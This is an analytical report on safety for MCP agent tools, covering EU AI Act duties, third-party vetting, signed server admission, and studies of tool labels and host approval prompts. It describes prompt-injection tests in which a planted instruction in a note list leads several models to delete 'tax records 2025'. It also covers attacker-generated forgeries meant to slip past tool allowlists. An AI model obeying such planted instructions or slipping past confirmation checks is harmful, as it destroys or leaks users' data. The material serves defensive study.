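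Article 25(2) comes closer to requiring a safety manual. If somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", where these are relevant to compliance. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting such a change. The rule covers AI systems, so it wouldn't normally apply to a simple deletion tool.

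None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. The amending law's text on EUR-Lex generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date until their design changes significantly. It also lets authorities fine breaches of Article 25(2) and (4).

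The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Article 25, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for suppliers' agreements. Those terms could include a standard list of assumptions of use, with a test for each. Tool authors whose open-source tools are exempt could also adopt the list.

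## The view that a third party should vet tools

A fourth view is that a third-party examiner should vet each tool once and publish a result that every host can use. The deletion tool's author both makes the claims in its safety manual and supplies the evidence for them. A host can test some of these claims on a dummy record, but many integrators couldn't judge an author's test report even if they had time to read it.

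The Model Context Protocol already relies on this kind of judgement when it lets hosts use the annotations of servers they trust. That trust can matter a lot because a host might run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking the user. In its post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) contrasts a company that runs its own servers behind a login with someone who installs a random server from the Internet. The protocol doesn't specify how a stranger's server could earn the same trust as the company's.

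Without an examiner, a hobbyist with one server might have to convince the makers of 100 hosts separately, and each maker would have to repeat much the same work for thousands of other servers. An examiner may also get better evidence than a host. A company that won't publish its remote server's code might show it to one examiner in confidence. An examiner who had seen the request-forgery flaw in Google's server would also have known to look for it in JPMorgan's.

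### Signed admission of servers

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way for a host to check that someone it trusts has approved a server. Metere's company makes the agent system Enclawed and wanted to connect it to Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without giving the model every tool on them, such as one that deletes all messages.

The server publishes a short document at a fixed web address. The document identifies the server and states how sensitive the data it handles may be, for example "internal" or "restricted". It also carries a digital signature, which only the holder of the signer's secret key can produce. The host keeps its own list of signers and of the levels each may approve. Before using the server, it makes eight checks in order and refuses at the first failure:

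1. The document is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signer and carries a signature.
3. The signer is on the host's list.
4. The signer's key has not expired.
5. The host lets this signer approve servers at the stated level.
6. The signature matches the document, so nobody has altered it.
7. The stated level is at least as high as the host requires.
8. If the document lists web addresses, the server is at one of them.

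A server whose document passes the check may connect, but this doesn't approve its tools. The operator lists the tools that the model may call on each server, and the host blocks calls to any others before sending anything. If the check fails, Enclawed's strict version blocks the connection, while the open version only warns.

All 48 of Metere's tests passed. In a larger campaign, a language model acting as the attacker produced 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list, for example by adding invisible characters, and 14,378 forged documents. The host refused all of them, but only a programming error could have let one through, because the list accepts only exact names and a forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. Metere's adversarial tests exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which didn't tie a document to the server's address, and he added the eighth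 check to fix it.

The tests don't show whether an approved server is safe. Metere relies on other defences to handle a server that misbehaves within its permitted tools. His design doesn't specify what a signer must examine, though an optional field can hold a word such as "tested". He lists a way to revoke approvals as future work.

The server with the drop-database tool was honest, so it might well have qualified for a signature. The list of permitted tools could have saved the database, but the operator writes that list and doesn't need an outside examiner to do it. The Gmail case had no outside examiner either, because Google publishes no signed description of the connection and Enclawed relied on its own. Metere argues that public servers publish no approvals because there is no standard format for them, and he wants the protocol's maintainers to adopt one. According to Model Context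 Protocol, the MCP project's Security Interest Group includes signed approvals among its subjects, but that is still some way from adopting a standard.

### Vetting what a tool does

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses what an examiner should look at. Its system gathers four kinds of evidence, each of which takes more resources to gather than the last. It reads the tool's description, records the tool's requests to the operating system, runs the tool in a mock environment to see its effects, and analyses its source code. Software turns the evidence into facts, such as "contacts the network without declaring it". The system then applies written rules to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it fully.

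They tried this on 16 tools. Eight were honest, and eight were malicious variants of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions, such as a PDF converter that sends the document's contents to a stranger. The table shows how many tools the rules rejected as the evidence accumulated.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Honest tools rejected (of 8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
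| Description only | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Plus operating-system requests | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| Plus effects in a mock environment | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

Vetting tools by their descriptions alone did no better than chance, unsurprisingly, since the malicious tools kept the benign ones' descriptions. Using source code exposed one more malicious tool but caused two benign ones to be rejected. One of these was a terminal controller whose code can run programs and capture the screen. These abilities are dangerous, but an administrator may install the tool to get them.

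Even the 88% accuracy overstates how well the system worked. At that level, it restricted all eight honest tools and gave a restriction or a warning to the two malicious tools it missed. A host would have had to handle all ten with care, with no clear way to tell which two were malicious. The rules didn't fully admit an honest tool at any level. With only 16 tools, a single different verdict would also change the accuracy by about six percentage points.

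A third party vetting remote servers would often have less evidence, because it can't record a server's requests to the operating system or read its code unless the operator cooperates.

Vetting also can't establish that a tool is safe for every task. Ravindran and Deochake give the example of two legitimate tools, one that reads database records and one that updates projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each passes vetting on its own, but an agent that uses both can publish the records. Ravindran and Deochake therefore add a second set of rules that check each call during a task, taking earlier calls into account, and block the GitHub update when it follows access to the records.

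The rules produced the correct decision in all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. They learned more from testing a version in ordinary program code without the rules about combining tools, which still got all 12 single calls right but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer workflows. An examiner could supply facts about each tool, but the host would still have to apply them to the task in progress.

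### What the existing directories check

Three directories already do some vetting. The official MCP Registry lists servers for any host, while OpenAI and Anthropic run directories for their own products. OpenAI calls the listed packages plugins or apps, and Anthropic calls them connectors. The table draws on the MCP Registry's moderation policy, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* and *Service terms*, and Anthropic's review rules.

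| Matter | Official MCP Registry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before listing | Confirms that the publisher controls the name it uses | Verifies the publisher's identity, and may scan the server or review it manually | Scans every server automatically, and tests each tool only for a "Verified" label |
| Annotations | A missing label is not a ground for removal | Requires true or false for read-only, destructive and open-world | Requires a title and whichever of read-only or destructive applies |
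| After listing | Removes illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers | Scans servers daily and holds back changed tool definitions until they pass | Conducts ongoing reviews |
| Disclaimer | Users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation" | OpenAI has not verified third-party apps, and people use them at their own risk | Verification is not a security audit or a guarantee |

The registry is the most neutral of the three and checks the least. Model Context Protocol leaves scanning server code to others, and Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the listings as self-reported information that other directories can build on.

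OpenAI asks for more evidence. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires the author of a plugin with an MCP server to supply five cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not, plus a test account if users have to sign in. The negative cases come closest to a safety test, although the author chooses them. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists mismatches between a tool's annotations and its behaviour as a common reason for rejection.

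Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can run tools labeled read-only without asking the user each time, but always asks before running tools labeled destructive. Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing, since no single label would fit it. In its answers to developers, Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations.

Anthropic reviews connectors more closely if they are flagged as highly useful to Claude's users, so a dangerous tool with few users may never get that review. Tools run the same way with or without the Verified label, so a tool labeled read-only can run without prompting the user even if no reviewer has tested that label. Anthropic once described Verified connectors as reviewed for "quality and security", but on its current page it refers to tests of quality and compatibility and disclaims a security audit.

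Both companies exclude tools that transfer money. This keeps some of the most dangerous tools out of the directories, but people who need a payment tool have to find one that neither company has vetted.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make hosts, so their reviews are more like a carmaker approving its own suppliers than an independent examination. A deletion tool with no built-in confirmation step could reasonably pass review for Claude, which always asks before a destructive call, but Cline would by default run the same tool without asking.

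### How an independent assessment covers a car part

A certificate for an SEooC avoids this problem by stating its conditions. Certification companies such as TÜV SÜD assess chips and software that suppliers have developed as SEooCs. ISO 26262 doesn't require an outside certificate. Even at ASIL D, the assessor may work for the supplier, as long as they are independent of the department that developed the part.

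Suppose an assessor certifies the monitoring chip from the relay example. The assessor can confirm that the chip detects a fault within 20 ms. If the vehicle then reaches a safe state within 25 ms of the alarm, the whole sequence takes at most 45 ms, which is inside the 50 ms limit. In the earlier notation, the certificate covers M ∩ A ⊆ G. The integrator still has to show that E ⊆ A, which is false for the vehicle with the slow relay, so that vehicle would be unsafe even with a certified chip.

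An examiner of the deletion tool could similarly confirm that it deletes only the numbered record, that the server rejects another customer's token, and that the instructions for restoring a backup work. Each host would still have to run its own tests. But the certificate would repeat the manual's four assumptions, so integrators would know which tests to run, which they can't learn from a checkmark in a directory.

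### Old approvals, gatekeepers and liability

A remote server's operator can change its code the day after an examiner approves it. OpenAI scans tool definitions for changes daily, but it keeps no copy of the server's code, and code changes take effect before any scan. The scans would therefore miss the shortened restoring period in the earlier example if the tool's definition had never mentioned the period. Supporters of vetting can reply that approvals could expire after a few weeks unless the examiner repeats the tests on dummy records. If a server runs on the user's own machine, the host can compare the code's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. There is no check this simple for a remote server, so approving one partly depends on trusting its operator.

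Critics also worry about how much power an examiner would have over authors. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to remove a tool at any time and for any reason. OpenAI also wants plugins to do things its own products can't, which has little to do with safety and could keep out a competitor. Anthropic answers such worries by promising a free listing and one review process for everyone, though it now chooses which connectors get the closer review. Users can also add a server that isn't in Anthropic's directory, and OpenAI lets authors appeal.

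Competition between examiners would further limit their power. In Metere's design, each host chooses which signers to trust, so an author rejected by one signer can try another. But if hosts choose different signers, a small author may need several approvals, which would remove much of the saving from a shared examiner.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a bad approval. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, the author is solely responsible for the app and must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims about it. OpenAI caps its liability under those terms at $100 and forbids authors to suggest, without its written agreement, that it has certified their apps. Anthropic also makes authors cover claims arising from their software and accepts no obligation to monitor it. A user who chose a tool because it was in the directory may therefore have no promise from anyone about the review.

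The companies can fairly reply that they charge little or nothing to list a tool, and that an examiner who had to pay for every missed fault would reject anything risky. A certificate with a stated scope would make some liability easier to accept, because the examiner would be liable only for the tests it claimed to have done. The examiner would probably charge for the risk, though. PayPal could afford the fee, but a hobbyist who gives a server away might not pay it, and hosts that accepted only certified tools would then lose access to that server.

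## Can a host rely on what a tool declares?

Dividing duties according to what tools declare only works if tool authors publish accurate declarations that omit nothing important. Supporters of a host duty doubt that authors will do this, and supporters of vetting want somebody else to check the declarations. Safety manuals for agent tools are still hypothetical, so the best evidence comes from the annotations and descriptions that authors already write.

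### How many tools have labels

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the annotations on 98,291 tools. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools, without calling any. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect.

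Of these tools, 74.0% have at least one of the four annotations and 61.7% have all four. But one publisher, Pipeworx, supplies 45.0% of the tools and puts all four annotations on every one. Without Pipeworx, only 52.8% have any annotation and 30.3% have all four. The most common combination (read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world) drops from 39.9% of tools to 7.3%, so this combination looks more like one company's template than a common judgement about what tools do.

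The census leaves out servers that people install on their own machines, because listing their tools would have meant running strangers' code. Afsar (2026) ran such code for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drawing 400 servers at random from 7,258 on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, and starting each one once, without fixing it or supplying passwords. Only 195 worked. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Authors annotated either all of a server's tools or none of them, with 72 servers fully annotated and 122 not annotated at all. The remaining server offered no tools. In a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so a survey of popular servers would make annotation look more common than it is.

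*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports an even lower figure, with annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools. Only 7% of the descriptions in that sample contained security information.

| Sample | Tools | Share with at least one annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without Pipeworx | 54,064 | 52.8% |
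| Afsar, installable servers drawn at random | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Tool authors do fill in what the protocol requires. All 1,856 tools in the last sample had a name and an input format, and Afsar found no fatal errors in the input formats. If the protocol made annotations compulsory, most authors would probably supply them, though some would do it without much thought.

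The "destructive" annotation is the one that matters for the drop-database tool. Authors set it to true or false on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but mostly on tools they also label read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools have the annotation where it applies, and authors label only 3.1%, or about 3,000 tools, as destructive. Leaving out Pipeworx barely changes this.

The real share of destructive tools is probably much higher than 3%. Yao and colleagues went through 40 code repositories by hand and classed 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) as destructive. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first comes from remote servers and the second from a sample of repositories that overrepresents popular ones. Yao and colleagues also estimate that about 12% of the tools they class as destructive do something reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Even so, the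 gap is big enough to suggest that many destructive tools lack the label.

The protocol tells hosts to assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, so a missing label doesn't mislead a host as a false one would. But a host that follows this rule gets little help from the labels. Excluding Pipeworx, 47.2% of the tools in the census have no annotations and 3.2% are labelled destructive by their author, so the host would treat about 15 unlabelled tools as dangerous for every tool labelled destructive. Users would see many unnecessary prompts, but they would risk losing a database only if the host's maker got tired of the prompts and relaxed the rule.

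### Descriptions that don't match the code

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether tools do what their authors say. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, a program gathered the main function and the helper functions it relies on, up to three calls deep. A language model then compared this code with the tool's name, input format and description.

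The researchers asked the model separately whether the description matched the code and whether it conflicted with the code. If the answers disagreed, a third prompt decided between them. The model missed more than half of the real mismatches in a hand-checked sample when asked only the first question. It caught all of them when asked only the second, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false alarms.

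Mismatches appeared in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description. At least one mismatch appeared on 35% of the servers.

To test the method, the researchers hand-checked 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. They found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches, and report that the method catches 97.5% of mismatches. That figure is too high, because half of the checked tools were flagged ones, compared with about 11% of the tools in the full study. If 5 in every 200 passed tools have a mismatch, the method missed about 380 among the 15,123 it passed. It would then catch about 83% of mismatches, and about 13% of tools with a description would have one. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five missed mismatches.

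About three quarters of the mismatches concern what the tool is for. The most common kind, at 35.4% of the total, is a description that includes features the code lacks. Often this only wastes time, as when a file search is supposed to cover cloud storage but looks only at the local disk. It's worse when the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool that submits orders to a trading exchange requires the user to explicitly approve each order first, but the code has no approval step and submits orders immediately. An integrator who believed the description might reasonably turn off the host's own approval prompt to avoid asking twice.

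The other quarter, found in about 470 tools, are side effects that the author didn't mention. One tool supposedly converts PDF files on the user's own machine but uploads them to an outside service. Another is supposed to repeat a message back but also adds a secret key from the server's settings. An agent that handles confidential documents could leak them through the PDF converter even if the model, the host and the user all behaved sensibly.

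Shi and colleagues didn't check annotations, so these figures don't measure how often annotations are wrong. An author could write a sloppy description and still correctly label the tool as destructive. But the same people write both, usually with nobody checking either, so the labels probably aren't much more accurate than the descriptions.

The study also doesn't establish how many of the mismatches were deliberate. Many probably arose because a developer changed the code without updating the description, or described a feature and never built it. One of the Python kits makes carelessness easy because, if an author doesn't supply a description, it uses the comment in the code that was written for other programmers. Afsar cites Bharti, who followed 19,099 registry servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. That is consistent with neglect, but showing that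 the descriptions had become outdated would require a count of code changes.

The trading tool's code would look the same whether its author meant to add the approval step later (drift) or wanted hosts to be less careful (deceit).

Carelessness and deceit need different remedies. A careless author isn't hiding anything, so a program like the one Shi and colleagues built could compare the description with the code at every release. This wouldn't stop a deceitful author with a remote server, who can show the checker one version of the code and run another. Past error rates are also a poor guide to deceit. If most hosts started to skip prompts for tools labeled read-only, attackers would have a new reason to put that label on destructive tools.

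### Twenty declarations at once

Suppose an agent has 20 tools, its safety depends on all 20 declarations being right, and each is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. A host could have declarations that are 95% accurate and still, more often than not, have at least one that is wrong.

Data theft works like this, because an attacker who wants to get a confidential document out needs only one way out. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, studied manifests that state where the data from each tool may go. The dangerous mistake is to let confidential data leave. If authors make M independent decisions and each is wrong with probability p, the probability of at least one hole is

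1 − (1 − p)^M

Developers usually report the share of attacks that a set of manifests blocks. That share is 1 − p for any number of tools, where p is the share of manifest decisions that are wrong. Karunanithi simulated sets of tools in which 30% of the tools read confidential data and 8% of the manifest decisions about those tools were wrong. The manifests blocked about 92% of attacks at every set size, but the share of sets with at least one hole rose from 22% with 10 tools to 99% with 200. Karunanithi ran the same tests in ChainCaps and OpenAPPA, two systems that enforce such manifests. Both enforced the wrong manifests as strictly as the right ones, and they made the same decision on all 488,400 test paths.

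The formula also gives the accuracy a host would need. To keep the probability of a hole at or below ε, each decision may be wrong with probability at most

p = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/M) ≈ ε/M

If a host relies on 20 declarations and accepts a 5% risk that at least one is wrong, each can have at most about a 0.26% chance of being wrong, assuming errors are independent. Shi and colleagues found an error rate of 11% for descriptions. A similar rate for declarations would be about forty times too high.

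This assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't when one person, team or template produces many declarations. If the same template produced all 20 and is right with probability 0.95, then all 20 are right with probability 0.95. But if the template is wrong, every tool that relies on it may have the same flaw. If four authors each wrote five declarations this way, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.95^4, or about 81%.

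Karunanithi measured this clustering by giving 15 language models the organisation's rules and having them write manifests for 28 tools, 19 of which read sensitive data. Five models never allowed the data to go anywhere it shouldn't, while one allowed it for 17 of the 19 tools. With errors this clustered, a set of 200 tools behaves as if it contained about 5 independent decisions instead of 60, and at the same 8% error rate the chance of at least one hole falls from 99% to 35%. But a set with a hole has about 14 of them on average, compared with about 5 if the errors were independent.

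Existing declarations also seem to cluster by server. Each of Afsar's servers had annotations on all of its tools or none, and in Shi and colleagues' study, about 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. An integrator estimating the risk should therefore count tool authors as well as tools.

Karunanithi then had the same 15 models write manifests for 114 real tools from the MCP servers of GitHub and three other software services, this time from the servers' own descriptions. Rules written by OpenAPPA's developers served as the correct answers. On average, the models' manifests blocked 89% of the attacks, but 9 of the 15 sets had at least one hole. Adding the organisation's rules to the prompt reduced that number to 6. One of those six sets contained a single mistake and blocked 92 of the 93 attacks.

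Each hole found in these tests is a path out, but the tests don't measure how likely an attacker is to find it. Twelve of the 15 models were also small, and two of the small models made most of the mistakes once the models had the rules. People who know their own tools might do better, but many tool authors now write their code with AI assistants and may well write their manifests the same way.

An integrator who tests the declarations too narrowly can also get a false sense of security. In one simulation, Karunanithi tried to send confidential data out only over the web and found a hole in about 30% of the 200-tool sets. Adding email and files to the tests revealed holes in 99% of the same sets.

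A harm is much less likely when it requires several failures at once. In the customer-record example, an unwanted deletion becomes permanent only if the employee approves it by mistake, the access token covers the wrong customer and the backup is missing. If each of these happens independently in 5% of cases, all three coincide in 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. Here, clustered failures raise the risk. An integrator who copies one bad configuration may get both the token and the backup wrong, which could make permanent deletion far more likely than 1 in 8,000. Declarations are therefore a better basis for preventing accidental deletions, where an author can require several separate precautions, than for preventing leaks, where one wrong declaration among many may be enough.

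### The dispute over untrusted labels

MCP's designers disagreed about annotations from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a host could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, went further, arguing that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. According to Model Context Protocol, the designers compromised by keeping annotations as untrusted hints and letting each host's maker decide how far to rely on a particular server's annotations.

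Hosmer's position is stronger than it may seem. A host that follows the protocol's defaults already treats a stranger's tool as destructive, so a "destructive" label changes nothing, and the host can't trust a "read-only" label. It therefore loses nothing by ignoring both when deciding whether to prompt the user. A stranger's labels help only a host that has relaxed the defaults, for example by prompting only for tools labeled destructive. Such a host would prompt for roughly 3% of the tools in the census and would run, without asking, every destructive tool whose author had omitted the label.

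Labels are more useful when the integrator has reason to trust the author, such as when one company runs both the server and the host. The company can then worry less about deceit and focus on drift, which it can check for whenever its developers change the code.

Since then, developers have proposed richer labels through MCP's formal process for changing the protocol, in which each Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) gets a number. Three of them bear on what a tool's author can declare:

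| Proposal | What it would add | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Labels for how sensitive or trustworthy data is | The host could stop private data from going to a tool that deals with outsiders |
| SEP-1984 | A broader set of labels for company policies and user interfaces | A company could write more specific rules about which tools need approval |
| SEP-1862 | A way to ask the server about a particular call before making it | A tool that can both read and delete could give a different answer for each |

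The last proposal would help with tools whose effect depends on their arguments, since an annotation today has to cover every possible call. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft of the second that it wasn't clear to him "exactly how a client would behave differently" with the new labels. All three would let authors declare more, but the host would still have to trust that the server's declarations were true.

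None of the three drafts is close to adoption. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed them as drafts in April 2026, and the interest group it set up can make recommendations but can't change the protocol. In its August roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) named five priorities for reviewers' limited time, and annotations weren't among them. By late November, Model Context Protocol had not listed any of the three drafts as accepted or final.

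There is also little time left before the next version, due on 30 March 2027. According to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), every proposal in a release must be final two and a half months beforehand, in this case by mid-January. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a working prototype and a sponsor, normally a working group, before the maintainers can accept it. The following release, in September 2027, therefore looks like the earliest realistic date for richer labels in the specification itself.

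### What an audit would have to measure

Most of the tool authors in these studies faced few consequences for a wrong declaration, so the figures show how accurate declarations are when authors have little reason to check them. But dividing duties by declaration would hold authors responsible for their mistakes. Audited error rates from settings where wrong declarations are penalized would do much to settle the argument.

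An auditor could recruit authors from a random sample of servers, since well-known servers would probably make declarations look more accurate than they usually are. Half of the authors, chosen at random, would agree to pay a fixed sum or lose their listing for any false declaration, and the other half would carry on as before. The auditor would then read the code where possible, call each tool on dummy data and compare what happened with what the author had declared. The auditor should count false "read-only" labels separately, because they can remove a prompt, whereas a false "destructive" label only adds one. The auditor should also report how errors cluster by author, since the same average could mean that a typical host has one wrong declaration or none. Refusals would bias the results, because careless and deceitful authors would be the most likely to refuse.

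The audit would have to cover about 1,170 randomly chosen tools and find no errors to give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.26% of declarations are wrong, as the 20-tool example requires. OpenAI could start smaller, because it already rejects plugins whose annotations don't match their behaviour. It could publish how many of the labels it checks are false, and how many are still false when the author resubmits the plugin.

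## Do hosts act on what tools declare or ask?

An accurate "destructive" label can protect a database only if the host acts on it, and a tool's question helps only if the host passes it on to a person. Yao and colleagues, who described the drop-database tool, read the source code of servers and hosts to measure how often hosts do either.

### How destructive tools ask for confirmation

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 17,554 usable Python, TypeScript or JavaScript repositories linked from the official MCP registry, taking the 200 most popular and another 800 at random. A program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because their names contained a word like "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies each coded 366 of the flagged tools, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models classed 269 as destructive,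 meaning a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The models also sorted the tools into five tiers, according to the strongest confirmation that the server provides by default.

| What the server does before acting | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
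| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply if no person answers | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server's side, with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%.

The models' coding seems reliable. Two people who hadn't seen the models' answers coded 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on the tier for 58. They agreed with the models on whether the tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 they felt sure about, and considered the action reversible or harmless in the other five. The models also put 30 made-up servers and 20 deliberately altered tools in the right tier.

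The flagging program was much less reliable. In 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full, it missed 83% of the destructive ones. The researchers used those 40 repositories to correct their estimates, so the headline figure depends heavily on a small sample. The share with neither a confirmation nor a label could be from 43% to 88%. The combined 90% is steadier, since leaving out any one of the repositories where the program missed tools keeps it between 87% and 91%.

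Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, the protocol's built-in way for a server to ask the user a question. The researchers read all 36 and found 168 tools that by default ask before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of these refuse, 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead.

Some tool authors leave confirmation out on purpose. One server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips it by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

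### What 41 hosts do by default

Many hosts don't act on what tools declare or ask. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts, including 25 finished applications and 16 development kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code handles an ordinary MCP tool call, under the settings of a fresh installation or, for kits, the minimal documented use. A second agent from another company traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

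| Default before an ordinary tool call | Applications | Development kits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decide from the tool's labels | 1 | 0 |
| Let a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven that ask include two code editors, VS Code and Zed, and Google's Gemini CLI. Most of the kits let a developer add an approval step. Seven kits have a dedicated option that is off by default, and five have a general hook where a developer can insert a check. The other four have neither.

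A destructive label made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts. Seven of them ask for approval with or without the label, and the other 32 ignore the label and have no approval step. The remaining two hosts are Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses labels to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code, where a language model decides. Codex CLI skips the prompt only for tools whose labels suggest they are safe, so it prompts for unlabelled tools too. VS Code also skips its prompt for tools labelled read-only. In practice, labels mainly remove prompts on Codex CLI and VS Code.

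The researchers then ran seven of the hosts against a small test server that deletes notes. When asked to delete a note called "old draft", the coding agent opencode and four development kits did so without showing an approval prompt. If the server required a confirmation flag, the model set the flag itself. Codex CLI and Crush, another coding agent, showed an approval dialog when a user was present, and cancelling it stopped the call.

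In a second test on the four kits, the list of notes ended with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The test ran each of five inexpensive models 240 times. GPT-4o-mini deleted the tax records in 215 runs, Qwen3.7-Flash in 153, Mistral Small in 101, Gemma 4 in 10 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. On the server whose only protection was a destructive label, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. The choice of kit hardly mattered, so users depended almost entirely on the model to ignore the instruction. Stronger models may well ignore it more often, but the kits add no protection by default when a model follows it.

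### Pairing tools with hosts

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 host applications and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. In 60.7% of pairs, no approval is required. The host asks for approval in 31.9%, and a request from the server reaches the user in only 2.9%. Most of the remaining pairs involve Qwen Code, which the researchers counted separately.

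The result depends mostly on which hosts are on the list. Sixteen of 25 applications is 64%, and the few servers that ask or refuse lower this by about three percentage points, to 60.7%. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%. These products contributed almost no unapproved pairs, since 60.7% of 25 and 47.5% of 32 are both about 15.2. However, the researchers had to rely on documentation for the seven products because they couldn't read the code.

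They also calculated what would happen if everyone on one side changed their default. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover pairs with a destructive tool, and the last covers tools that the program had flagged but turned out to be harmless.

| Change | Runs without approval | Server refuses | User asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
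| Every application prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions would have saved the database in the drop-database case, but it achieves little in general because so few tools include any.

Prompting unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive works far better. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose authors labelled them as safe. Including the tools that the flagging program missed raises this figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. However, users would have to answer prompts about 82.6% of the harmless pairs. These pairs cover only harmless tools that looked dangerous enough to flag, but many ordinary tools also lack labels and would trigger prompts.

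If destructive tools always refused to run without an answer from the user, nothing would run unapproved, but most of the tools would stop working. By default, 18 of the 25 applications (72%) can't relay a question. The share of refusals would be slightly lower because a few tools reach the user another way, such as through a web page. Six of the 18 applications already ask the user themselves, but the server can't detect this, so it would refuse a deletion that the user had just approved.

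Yao and colleagues propose to fix this with a signal that a host would use to declare that it obtains a person's approval. A tool could then refuse only where nobody had been asked. The six applications are 24% of the 25, so the signal would cut refusals from 71% to roughly 47%. The other 12 applications would still have to add a prompt or start relaying questions.

The signal would have to describe the particular call. A host that normally asks for approval might skip the prompt because the user once clicked "always allow", or because the tool is falsely labeled read-only. If the host still sent its usual signal, the tool would delete the data without anyone having approved the deletion. Hosts now declare their capabilities with every request, so they could leave the signal out when they skip a prompt, though the server would still have to trust the host to do so.

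All these percentages describe default settings, which users and companies can change. They also count every pairing equally, so a rarely used chat application paired with an obscure server weighs as much as VS Code paired with a popular one. They don't show how many people run destructive tools without approval, or how many calls do damage.

### Approval steps elsewhere

A much larger survey found much the same in less popular software. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, searched GitHub for open-source applications that connect to MCP servers and found 1,723. They read 50 by hand to decide which controls to look for, then used a language model to classify the rest. In a later check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's answers were correct, excluding answers where it was unsure.

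| Control in the application's code | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Keeps a log of at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance | 77.2% |
| Stops a call until the user approves it | 37.2% |
| Neither of the last two | 20.0% |

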